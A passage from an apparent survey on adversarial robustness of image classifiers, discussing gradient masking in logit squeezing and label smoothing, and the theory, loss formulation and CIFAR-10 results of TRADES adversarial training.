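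Gradient-free attacks gave mixed results at first. Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at randomly perturbed inputs, and a single run left the squeezed MNIST model at 54.1% accuracy. A bumpy loss surface can mislead SPSA's gradient estimates too, but random search avoids this problem because it uses no gradient. *Square Attack* (2019), which introduced the random-search attack used in AutoAttack, reports a single run of at most 20,000 queries per image on the same published models. On MNIST, it reduced accuracy to 2.6% for logit squeezing and 6.1% for clean logit pairing. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 7.2% and 0.2%, respectively. PGD with many restarts could take up to two million gradient steps per MNIST image to reach similar figures.

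### A more mixed verdict on ALP

Mosbach and colleagues were less dismissive of ALP. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on clean images with the adversarial pairing term kept 10.7% accuracy under their strongest attack, 3.4 points more than one trained on half clean and half adversarial images without pairing. On MNIST, adding pairing raised accuracy from 88.2% to 89.9% for training on the half-and-half mix, but lowered it from 88.0% to 85.7% for training on adversarial images alone.

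On Tiny ImageNet, when training used only adversarial images, adding pairing raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of each robust figure is more than one point, so the gain is indistinguishable from zero. Pairing helped more when training used half clean and half adversarial images, raising robust accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5%.

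Mosbach and colleagues left open whether these small gains were real or came from a distorted loss surface. A later test by Summers and Dinneen suggests they were partly real and partly due to the distortion. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), ALP beat adversarial training by 3.1 points under 1,000 steps of PGD, but by only 0.7 points under SPSA, which they ran on a sample of 1,000 images.

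### How flat logits mislead an attack

Label smoothing makes the mechanism easier to see, because the logits that minimise its loss can be calculated. It changes the labels instead of adding a penalty. With $K$ classes and smoothing factor $\alpha$, the target probability becomes $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ for the true class and $\alpha/K$ for each other class.

Cross-entropy with ordinary labels keeps falling as the logit margin grows, so the optimal logits are infinite. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that logit squeezing and label smoothing both make them finite. For label smoothing with ten classes and $\alpha=0.9$, the targets are 0.19 for the true class and 0.09 for each other class, so the optimal logit margin is $\ln(0.19/0.09)=0.75$. The loss rises if the margin is larger or smaller. Fu, Chen and colleagues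 (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, found logits between about −0.08 and 0.7 in a network trained this way, compared with −5 to 15 in one trained without smoothing.

PGD on cross-entropy follows the gradient

$$\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}=\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x(z_i-z_y)$$

Each term points towards one wrong class, and the probabilities set the weights. When the logits are small and nearly equal, all nine wrong classes get similar weights. The attack then moves in an averaged direction, which may not lead to the class whose boundary is closest. (Multiplying the logits by a constant before the attack sharpens these weights, a trick that matters for the margin-based losses covered later.)

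The logit gradients also shrink, because the loss trains the network to hold its logits at fixed, modest values on the training images and, with added noise, near them. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a uniform reduction would not weaken the attack. But where the surface is almost flat, small local ripples can determine the sign and start the attack in a poor direction.

Experiments by Fu and colleagues suggest that the poor starting direction weakens attacks more than the choice of loss does. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with $\alpha=0.9$ and no adversarial examples or noise, and attacked it at 8/255. Twenty steps of PGD on cross-entropy left 74.83% accuracy, and switching to a margin loss lowered it only to 74.10%. Aiming at different wrong classes over 18 restarts lowered it to 25.02%. The most effective attack used 20 restarts, with starting points chosen to produce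 varied logits, and left 0.15%. The same attack lowered a PGD-AT network's accuracy only from 51.24% to 49.13%.

### The dispute over label smoothing

Researchers had known since 2016 that label smoothing gives a little robustness. Kannan and colleagues measured only 1.6% robustness from it on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the measured robustness depended on the number of attack steps. Summers and Dinneen trained a network with label smoothing alone and measured 49.4% accuracy under five steps of PGD, close to the result for adversarial training, but 41.7% under ten steps, 34.4% under twenty and 7.2% under 1,000. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, twenty steps reduced accuracy to 0.2%.

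The most ambitious case for these methods came a few months later. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, proposed that either method, used aggressively and with Gaussian noise, could replace adversarial training. They did not cite Mosbach and colleagues, whose paper had appeared a year earlier. Their reasoning starts from a linear estimate of the smallest perturbation that turns class $y$ into class $k$:

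$$\epsilon_L=\frac{z_y-z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_k\|_1}$$

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, and the denominator is how fast a perturbation under the l-infinity norm can close it. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so smaller logits help only if the gradients shrink by a larger factor than the gap does. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training has this effect, and that smoothing or squeezing reproduces it when combined with noise. Without noise, both methods had 0% accuracy under PGD on MNIST. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) also attributes the benefit of smoothing to smaller differences between logit gradients, but limits its claim to "at least" gradient-based attacks.

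The estimate is weak evidence because it uses the gradient at the clean image. If the surface is flatter there than nearby, $\epsilon_L$ will be too large, for the same reason a one-step attack fails.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one of Shafahi and colleagues' squeezed networks had 90.49% accuracy on clean images and 52.30% under twenty steps of PGD on cross-entropy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network was about three points less accurate on clean images and six points less accurate under attack. When Shafahi and colleagues tried stronger attacks, nine restarts lowered the squeezed network's accuracy only to 49.86%, but 1,000 steps on a margin loss lowered it to 40.94%. They conceded that this was less robust than adversarial training, but argued that squeezing was faster to train, more accurate on clean images and better against weaker attacks. They denied that it masked gradients,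 because accuracy fell to zero with an unlimited perturbation budget and the loss looked smooth around eight test images. Neither check is conclusive. They also reported long runs and restarts separately, whereas the attack that had broken squeezing a year earlier combined them with much larger steps.

Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021), in *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, concluded that Gaussian noise with label smoothing does not make a network more robust and that its apparent success comes from gradient masking. They proposed a measure based on the curvature of the loss surface and a check that uses black-box attacks, and found that the performance of some false defences dropped by up to 32% compared with earlier evaluations.

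Evidence from transferred attacks is less consistent. Fu and colleagues crafted PGD perturbations on an ordinary network and applied them to other networks. Their label-smoothed network kept only 8.15% accuracy, while a PGD-AT network kept 85.15%. In an earlier test of the same kind, Summers and Dinneen's label-smoothed network kept 66.7%, but their attack was probably weaker, since even a second ordinary network kept 26.8% accuracy under it.

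Kanai and colleagues partly defend small logits. They tested CIFAR-10 networks with Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so should not be hindered by gradient masking. At 8/255, the attack reduced an ordinary wide network's accuracy to 0.2%, but left 30.2% with logit squeezing and 38.4% with label smoothing. They concluded that these methods do more than obscure gradients. That may be true, but the figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy from a single attack with 5,000 queries per image. When added to adversarial training, where there is less masking to inflate the results, the same methods changed CIFAR-10 accuracy under Square Attack by at most 1.1 points. Small logits are also not enough for robustness. When Kanai and colleagues capped the logits with a standard bounded function, the network stayed vulnerable if the function's inputs were large.

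Label smoothing is still used as a minor part of adversarial training. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) cites earlier findings that moderate smoothing improves robustness and too much reduces it, and notes that recent leading methods use higher amounts. It also shows that combining smoothing with one-step adversarial training from a large random start produces a network that masks its gradients and looks more robust than it is.

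## TRADES: splitting robust error into natural and boundary error

The logit penalties came with intuitions about why they should help, but no proof connected them to robust error. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang and colleagues instead started from robust error. They split it into two parts, found a differentiable upper bound on each, and used the sum of the bounds to design a training loss called TRADES ("TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization"). The split is exact and the bound is correct, but the bound guarantees less than it may seem to, and the loss that people train with doesn't satisfy all of the bound's conditions.

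### The decomposition

The theory covers two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The network gives each input a single score $f(x)$ and predicts the class that matches its sign, so $f(x)y$ is positive when the prediction is right. A score of exactly zero counts as an error. Write $x'$ for any allowed perturbed copy of $x$. The three errors are then

- natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$, the probability that $f(x)y\le 0$
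- robust error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$, the probability that $f(x')y\le 0$ for some $x'$
- boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$, the probability that $f(x)y>0$ but $f(x)f(x')\le 0$ for some $x'$.

The identity behind TRADES is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f)+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

Robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error. An input that the network misclassifies counts toward robust error, because "no change" is an allowed perturbation, and toward natural error. It doesn't count toward boundary error, which covers only inputs that the network classifies correctly. For a correctly classified input, $f(x)$ and $y$ have the same sign, so a perturbed copy is misclassified exactly when its score is zero or has the opposite sign to $f(x)$, which is the condition for boundary error.

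The same argument works for more than two classes if "a different prediction" replaces "a different sign". For example, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.7% and a robust error of at least 54.2%, so its boundary error was at least 41.5%. Most of the images it misclassified under attack were ones it classified correctly without perturbation.

### A case where accuracy and robustness conflict

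Zhang and colleagues wanted to weight natural and boundary error separately, because lowering one can raise the other. In their example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the interval is divided into stripes of width $\epsilon$. The stripes alternate between negative and positive labels, starting with negative. With $\epsilon=0.1$ there are ten stripes.

The Bayes classifier, which predicts the more likely class at each input, makes no natural errors here. But every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a stripe with the other label, so an attacker can always change its prediction. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, and no attack can increase its error.

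| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always positive | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The conflict depends on the stripes being narrow. If each were ten times as wide as $\epsilon$, only about a fifth of the inputs would lie within $\epsilon$ of a border, so the Bayes classifier would have a robust error of about 20%, well below the constant classifier's 50%. The example proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict when the correct label changes within the perturbation budget. It doesn't explain a conflict on photographs if, as most researchers assume, a change of 8/255 per pixel never alters what a picture shows.

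### Calibrated losses and the psi-transform

Both parts of the robust error are counts, so both need a surrogate. Let $\phi$ be a surrogate loss applied to $f(x)y$, such as the hinge loss $\max\{1-\alpha,0\}$ or the logistic loss $\log_2(1+e^{-\alpha})$. Suppose that at some input the label is positive with probability $\eta$ and the network's score is $\alpha$. The expected loss at that input is

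$$C_\eta(\alpha)=\eta\,\phi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$$

Let $H(\eta)$ be the lowest value (strictly, the infimum) of $C_\eta$ over all scores, and $H^-(\eta)$ the lowest value over scores that are zero or favour the less likely class. The loss is classification-calibrated if $H^-(\eta)>H(\eta)$ whenever $\eta\ne\tfrac12$, meaning that a wrong decision must give a higher $C_\eta$ than the best possible score does. Without this condition, minimising the surrogate could lead to the wrong class even with unlimited data.

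The psi-transform measures how much more a wrong decision costs. Write $\theta=|2\eta-1|$, which is 0 for a label that is a coin toss and 1 for a certain label. Then $\psi$ is the largest convex function that never exceeds

$$\tilde\psi(\theta)=H^-\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right)-H\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right)$$

For the hinge loss with $\eta=0.8$, the best score is 1, with an expected loss of 0.4. The best score on the wrong side is 0, with an expected loss of 1. The difference between these losses is 0.6, which equals $\theta$. In general, $\psi(\theta)=\theta$ for the hinge loss, while $\psi(0.6)$ is only about 0.28 for the logistic loss.

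Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe introduced this transform in 2006 to convert a bound on the surrogate loss into a bound on the error. With stars for the lowest values that any classifier can reach, and $\mathcal{R}_\phi$ for the expected surrogate loss, their result is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}\le\psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big)$$

If the surrogate loss is 0.01 above its minimum, the hinge loss guarantees a natural error within 0.01 of the best possible, but the logistic loss guarantees only that it is within about 0.12. The logistic bound is looser because $\psi$ is roughly quadratic near zero, so its inverse behaves like a square root. In the doctoral thesis *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, Zhong (2025) proves that all smooth losses of this type have this square-root rate.

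### The upper bound

Theorem 3.1 of the TRADES paper combines this inequality with the decomposition. For any non-negative, classification-calibrated $\phi$ with $\phi(0)\ge1$, any measurable $f$, any data distribution and any $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}\le\psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{x'}\phi\!\left(\frac{f(x)f(x')}{\lambda}\right)$$

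The first term on the right covers the natural error, by the 2006 result. The second covers the boundary error. If an input contributes to the boundary error, some $x'$ within the budget has $f(x)f(x')\le0$, so the inner maximum is at least $\phi(0)$, which is at least 1. Otherwise the maximum is at least 0. The penalty is therefore never smaller than the indicator it replaces, and averaging over inputs gives the bound. This step requires $\phi$ to be non-increasing. The theorem does not state this condition, but all four of Zhang and colleagues' example losses (hinge, sigmoid, exponential and logistic) satisfy it.

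The left-hand side is the network's robust error minus the lowest possible *natural* error, not the lowest possible robust error. On the stripes, the lowest natural error is 0 and the lowest robust error is 1/2, so the left-hand side is at least 1/2 for every classifier, and therefore so is the right-hand side. If the bound is small, the network must be robust, but minimising the bound need not give the lowest possible robust error.

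The choice of $\lambda$ matters for the same reason. With the hinge loss on the stripes, we can compare classifiers whose scores have the same magnitude everywhere. At $\lambda=1$, the lowest value of the bound is 1 for the constant classifier and 1.75 for the Bayes classifier. At $\lambda=4$, these values are 1.5 and 1.25, so the bound is now lower for the Bayes classifier, although its robust error is twice as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the same tendency at the extremes, where the solution approaches the Bayes classifier as $\lambda$ grows and the constant classifier as $\lambda$ shrinks. The theorem holds for every $\lambda$ and provides no basis for choosing one.

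### How tight the bound is

Zhang and colleagues describe their bound as the tightest possible one that holds for all distributions and all classifiers. The support for this is Theorem 3.2. If $\phi(\alpha)$ tends to 0 as $\alpha$ grows, then for any gap $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and any tolerance $\xi>0$ there are a distribution, a classifier and a $\lambda$ such that $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}=\theta$ and

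$$\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_\phi\le\psi\!\left(\theta-\mathbb{E}\max_{x'}\phi\!\left(\frac{f(x)f(x')}{\lambda}\right)\right)+\xi$$

The reverse inequality, without the $\xi$, is Theorem 3.1 rearranged, so the bound is exact in these cases up to an arbitrarily small error. No tighter bound holds for all distributions and classifiers.

This is a statement about the worst case, and the proof uses an unusual one. There are two possible inputs, both at least as likely to be positive as negative, and the classifier answers "negative" everywhere. It therefore has no decision boundary, and its boundary error is zero. The proof then chooses $\lambda$ so small that the penalty almost vanishes, leaving the 2006 bound on natural error, which was already known to be tight. The new part of TRADES is the use of the penalty to bound boundary error, but the theorem doesn't show how closely the penalty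 tracks that error for a classifier that has a decision boundary.

An experiment on MNIST comes closer to testing this. Zhang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to distinguish the digits 1 and 3 with a budget of 0.1, using the hinge loss so $\psi^{-1}$ has no effect. An ordinary network made no errors on this task, so they set both starred quantities to zero. They then estimated the two sides of Theorem 3.1 on the test images with 20 steps of PGD, for values of $\lambda$ from 2 to 5. The two sides differed by 0.0059 to 0.0068, which they took as evidence that the bound is tight.

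The gap is small in absolute terms, but the error is small too. Robust accuracy was between 99.34% and 99.43%, so the left-hand side was only 0.0057 to 0.0066, and the bound was about twice the error it was meant to estimate. Almost any reasonable bound would be close to zero on such an easy task, and the experiment doesn't show whether the factor of two would persist on CIFAR-10, where robust error is around one half.

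### From the bound to a training loss

For two classes, the theorem suggests minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(x)y\big)+\max_{x'}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

This already departs from the bound, because it leaves out $\psi^{-1}$. Zhang and colleagues explain in a footnote that they omitted it for simplicity and rely on $\lambda$ to approximate its effect. The omission makes no difference for the hinge loss, but for the logistic loss a constant cannot reproduce a square root, which is much steeper near zero than farther away.

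The extension to more than two classes is a heuristic, as they acknowledge. They replace $\phi$ with a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that is calibrated for many classes, such as cross-entropy, and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),y\big)+\tfrac1\lambda\max_{x'}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

This formula comes without a multi-class version of Theorem 3.1. It also moves $\lambda$ from inside the surrogate to a factor in front of it. In the two-class bound, the penalty is at least 1 for any input with a boundary error, regardless of $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is outside the surrogate, a large value can shrink the penalty below the boundary-error count it is supposed to bound.

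The KL divergence, which TRADES uses in practice, weakens the link further. Suppose a two-class network outputs (0.51, 0.49) on a clean image and (0.49, 0.51) on a perturbed copy. The prediction has changed, so the theory requires a penalty of at least 1, but the KL divergence is about 0.0008. With two classes, the cross-entropy between the outputs is at least $\ln 2$ whenever the prediction changes. The KL divergence subtracts the entropy of the clean output, which removes that minimum, so a small KL penalty doesn't imply a small boundary error. A small penalty limits how much the output can change, which prevents a change of prediction only where the network is confident enough.

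The theory doesn't show that TRADES is a better objective than PGD-AT, whose loss is also an upper bound on robust error. Zhang and colleagues argue that the PGD-AT bound might not be tight on complex problems and might not capture the trade-off, but they don't prove any comparison between the two bounds. On the stripes, with the hinge loss, a constant score of 1 and $\lambda=1$, both bounds equal 1, while the true robust error is 1/2.

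The two objectives are in fact closely related. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, consider versions in which a true distance $D$ between probability distributions replaces the KL divergence and cross-entropy. A true distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. For any weight $\beta\ge1$ on the penalty, they prove that

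$$\mathcal{R}^D_{\text{PGD-AT}}\le\mathcal{R}^D_{\text{TRADES}}\le(1+2\beta)\,\mathcal{R}^D_{\text{PGD-AT}}$$

If either loss approaches zero, so does the other. At $\beta=6$, a common setting, the factor is 13, which is large enough that the two losses can favour different networks. KL divergence is not a distance in this sense, so the result applies to TRADES only by analogy.

### Calibration for robust error

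In Theorem 3.1, "calibrated" refers to ordinary classification error. A stronger guarantee would be that minimising the surrogate also minimises *robust* error. A surrogate is consistent if every sequence of classifiers whose surrogate loss approaches its minimum also has an error that approaches its minimum. Calibration is the corresponding condition for one input at a time. In ordinary classification the two are equivalent, provided that any classifier is allowed. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, point out that the robust problem doesn't reduce to separate inputs, because whether an input counts as an error depends on predictions throughout its neighbourhood. Calibration therefore doesn't necessarily imply consistency in the robust problem.

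Convex losses, which include the hinge, logistic and exponential losses, fail even the weaker test. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex surrogate is calibrated for robust error when the classifiers are linear. The trouble comes from inputs whose label is close to a coin toss. If $\eta=\tfrac12$, convexity implies that

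$$\tfrac12\phi(\alpha)+\tfrac12\phi(-\alpha)\ge\phi(0)$$

so a score of zero is at least as good as any other. But a score of zero lies on the decision boundary, where the attacker always wins and the robust error is 1. A score far from zero on either side would bring it down to 1/2. Bao and colleagues recommend non-convex losses that penalise scores close to the boundary. Non-convexity alone isn't enough, however. They found that the sigmoid loss, one of the four examples in the TRADES paper, is not calibrated for robust error either. For this loss $\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)$ is constant, so with a coin-toss label every score costs the same.

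Meunier and colleagues reached the same negative conclusion about convex losses for both calibration and consistency. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) extended the analysis to non-linear models and concluded that many commonly used losses have no guarantee. They obtained positive results for several families of loss under realisability assumptions, which roughly require that some classifier in the chosen set makes no robust errors.

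Consistency describes what happens as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum, which a trained network never exactly reaches. Zhong therefore studies H-consistency bounds, where H is the set of classifiers that training can choose from. Such a bound limits how far a classifier's error is from the best in H, given how far its surrogate loss is from the best in H. It resembles Theorem 3.1 but compares with the best available robust error. Zhong proves that, under mild assumptions, no useful H-consistency bound exists for the worst-case version of any convex loss or of the sigmoid loss. One does exist for the $\rho$-margin loss, which falls from 1 at a score of zero to 0 at a score of $\rho$ and is flat elsewhere. When the label is a coin toss, the average loss is 1 at a score of zero and 1/2 at any score beyond $\rho$, the same as the robust errors.

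These theorems mostly concern losses of the PGD-AT form, in which the attacker maximises $\phi(f(x')y)$, so they don't directly apply to TRADES. The two-class version of TRADES avoids the failure described above. With the hinge loss and a label equally likely to be either class, its penalty is 1 when the scores are zero and disappears when they are large enough, so it pushes scores away from the boundary.

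The version of TRADES with KL divergence is not calibrated, so its loss can approach the minimum while the robust error does not. Robey and colleagues remark, without a proof, that approximating a divergence term leaves the TRADES objective uncalibrated. A simple example supports this. Suppose the label is a coin toss at every input. The loss is then lowest when the network outputs (0.5, 0.5) everywhere, since this minimises the cross-entropy and makes the penalty zero. Now let the output alternate between (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) in stripes of width $\epsilon$. The cross-entropy is about 0.0002 above its minimum and the KL divergence is at most 0.0008. Moving both outputs closer to one half brings the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum. But every input still has a point within $\epsilon$ where the network makes the opposite prediction, so the robust error stays at 1, while a constant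 prediction would achieve 1/2.

Few CIFAR-10 images have labels close to a coin toss, so this flaw may have little effect there. A more practical concern is that a lower surrogate loss may not mean a more robust network. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025), Le, Dao and colleagues prove that a worst-case loss ranks all classifiers in the same order as robust error only if the loss is the error count itself, up to a positive factor and a constant for each label. With cross-entropy, a perfectly robust classifier can rank below one with almost no robust accuracy. In the ten-class example of Robey and colleagues from the opening section, the correct output has a higher cross-entropy than the wrong one, so a network that always gave the correct output would rank below one that always gave the wrong output. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that were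 ranked in opposite orders by their attack's estimates of worst-case loss and robust error.

### Does the loss create part of the trade-off?

Pang and colleagues trace part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness to the surrogate. Let $p(x)$ be the true distribution of labels at $x$, and $q(x)$ the network's output. Ordinary training with cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from $p(x)$ to $q(x)$, so the ideal network has $q=p$. PGD-AT, in their formulation, instead minimises

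$$\mathbb{E}\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x')\big)$$

This penalises differences in output within the neighbourhood of $x$, even where the true distribution changes. Suppose the first of two classes has a true probability of 0.6 at $x$ and 0.9 at some allowed $x'$. A network that reproduces both values exactly still incurs a loss of at least 0.31. The true distribution therefore generally does not minimise the loss, and training favours a smoother one. Pang and colleagues consider this one of the essential reasons for the trade-off.

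Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the output at $x'$ with the true distribution at $x'$:

$$\mathbb{E}\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,q(x')\big)$$

A network with $q=p$ now has zero loss. But nobody knows $p(x')$, and the attacker would also need its gradient. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate the gradient with generative methods, but the estimates were too noisy to use.

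They found a way around this by replacing the KL divergence with a true distance $D$. Let $C^D$ be the average, over inputs, of the largest distance between $p(x)$ and $p(x')$ within the budget. The triangle inequality gives

$$\big|\mathcal{R}^D_{\text{PGD-AT}}-C^D\big|\le\mathcal{R}^D_{\text{SCORE}}\le\mathcal{R}^D_{\text{PGD-AT}}+C^D$$

The upper bound means reducing the usual robust loss also limits SCORE. The lower bound means this stops helping once the usual loss reaches $C^D$, because below that point the network is smoother than the data and the lower bound on SCORE rises again. In a one-dimensional simulation with $C^D$ of about 0.12, SCORE began to rise when the usual loss reached roughly that value.

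This argument concerns the surrogate and doesn't change the usual test of robustness. Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely label stays the same within the budget, even if its probability varies. Under that assumption, a network with $q=p$ minimises both natural and robust error, so the two don't conflict in principle. The striped distribution violates the assumption at every input, so the two accounts don't contradict each other. For small changes to photographs, their assumption seems much more realistic than the stripes, which makes the stripes a poor model of the trade-off seen on CIFAR-10.

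It is less certain whether SCORE explains that trade-off. True distances worked poorly as training losses, so Pang and colleagues used squared error, for which their theorem gives a weaker bound. In TRADES, replacing the KL divergence with squared error raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 83.5% and barely changed accuracy under AutoAttack. In PGD-AT, switching to squared error raised accuracy under AutoAttack by one point and slightly lowered clean accuracy. The squared-error runs also used half the learning rate, so the loss may not account for the whole difference. Pang and colleagues expect some trade-off to remain with any finite training set, because a network with too little data cannot learn the true distribution.

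## TRADES in practice: the KL term, its weight and its variants

In practice, TRADES on a problem with many classes minimises the average over training images of

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

*Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (2022) describes this loss as two KL divergences, one from the label to the clean output and one from the clean output to the perturbed output. The first can stand in for cross-entropy because the two differ only by a constant when the label is fixed.

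Take the three-class example from the opening section, with outputs (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) on the clean image and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) on the perturbed copy. The divergence is

$$0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.5}+0.15\ln\tfrac{0.15}{0.4}+0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.1}=0.194$$

The clean cross-entropy is 0.223, so at $\beta=6$ the total loss is $0.223+6\times0.194=1.39$. The penalty makes up more than four fifths of it, although the predicted class has not changed.

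### One training step

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* gives the following procedure for CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a perturbation budget of 0.031, just under 8/255.

1. Take a batch of 128 images and compute the network's output on each.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel.
3. Compute the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of the divergence between the clean output and the current output. Move each pixel by 0.007 in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clip the result to the budget.
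4. Repeat step 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Compute the full loss with the resulting images and update the network's weights.

The attack needs the noise in step 2 to get started. The divergence between the clean output and itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient at the clean image is also zero and PGD would not move from there. (An attack on cross-entropy with the label doesn't have this problem, because the clean image is not normally a minimum of that loss.) The noise is tiny, about a quarter of one brightness level on the 0–255 scale, but it is enough because PGD takes a full-sized step however small the gradient is.

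The attack never uses the label. It looks for any large change in the output, so if the network misclassifies the clean image, the attack may move the output towards the correct class. *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attacks, offers the same procedure under the name TPGD. Its code computes the clean logits once and holds them fixed, which is correct for the attack because they do not depend on the perturbation.

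*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the clean cross-entropy dominates the TRADES gradient in the first epochs (passes through the training data). This is presumably because an untrained network gives similar outputs for all images, so the KL term has little divergence to penalise.

### Cross-entropy in the paper, KL in the code

The TRADES paper writes the penalty as a cross-entropy between the two outputs, but the released code uses KL divergence. The two differ by the entropy $H(p)$ of the clean output $p$, a measure of how unsure the network is. With $q$ for the perturbed output,

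$$\mathrm{CE}(p,q)=-\sum_i p_i\ln q_i=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

In the example, the cross-entropy of 0.807 is the sum of the clean prediction's entropy, 0.613, and the KL term, 0.194. The entropy doesn't depend on the perturbation, so an exact attack finds the same worst case with either KL or cross-entropy, but the weight update differs. With cross-entropy, the total loss at $\beta=6$ would be 5.07 instead of 1.39, and 3.68 of that would be a penalty on the network's uncertainty about the clean image.

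*On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) drops the entropy term from its analysis as redundant, because the ordinary loss on the clean image already pushes the network towards confident outputs. The overlap is only partial, because the entropy term rewards confidence in whichever class the network already ranks highest, while the ordinary loss rewards it only in the correct class. Leaving the entropy term out still seems sensible in practice, although this loses the minimum penalty for a changed prediction that the two-class theory relies on.

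### The weight beta

The theory gives no value for $\beta$, so Zhang and colleagues chose it by experiment. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\beta$ and attacked each trained model with 20 steps of PGD. The last column of the table gives the measured boundary error, which is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. It is a lower bound on the true boundary error.

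| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Measured boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 32.65% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

As $\beta$ grows, each additional point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points and increases robust accuracy by 3.5. Raising it from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and increases robust accuracy by only 0.4. Someone who cared equally about the two accuracies would choose 2 or 3 here. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, there was almost no trade-off, probably because the task is easier. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65%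 and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

Zhang and colleagues recommend values of $\beta$ between 1 and 10, and used 1 and 6 in their main experiments. $\beta=6$ became the convention. In June 2026, *SORA* still used it, with a ten-step attack, for its TRADES baseline on CIFAR-10.

How much clean accuracy TRADES loses depends on the data as well as on $\beta$. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, used TRADES with $\beta=5$ and a budget of 4/255 on five sets of small medical images. Compared with ordinary training, TRADES lowered balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, by between 2 and 12 points. On tissue images it fell from 88.55% to 76.08%. Under AutoAttack, balanced accuracy was between 57% and 74% for the TRADES networks and almost zero for the ordinary networks. The TRADES networks were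 also more accurate under blur, noise and similar corruptions on most of the datasets. On the corrupted tissue images, their balanced accuracy was 45.78%, compared with 24.89% for the ordinary network.

### The original results

The main CIFAR-10 experiments used WRN-34-10, a wide residual network much larger than ResNet-18. The results below are for a 20-step PGD attack.

| | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=6$ | Change (points) |
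|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.64% | 84.92% | −3.7 |
| Robust accuracy | 49.14% | 56.61% | +7.5 |
| Natural error | 11.36% | 15.08% | +3.7 |
| Measured boundary error | 39.50% | 28.31% | −11.2 |

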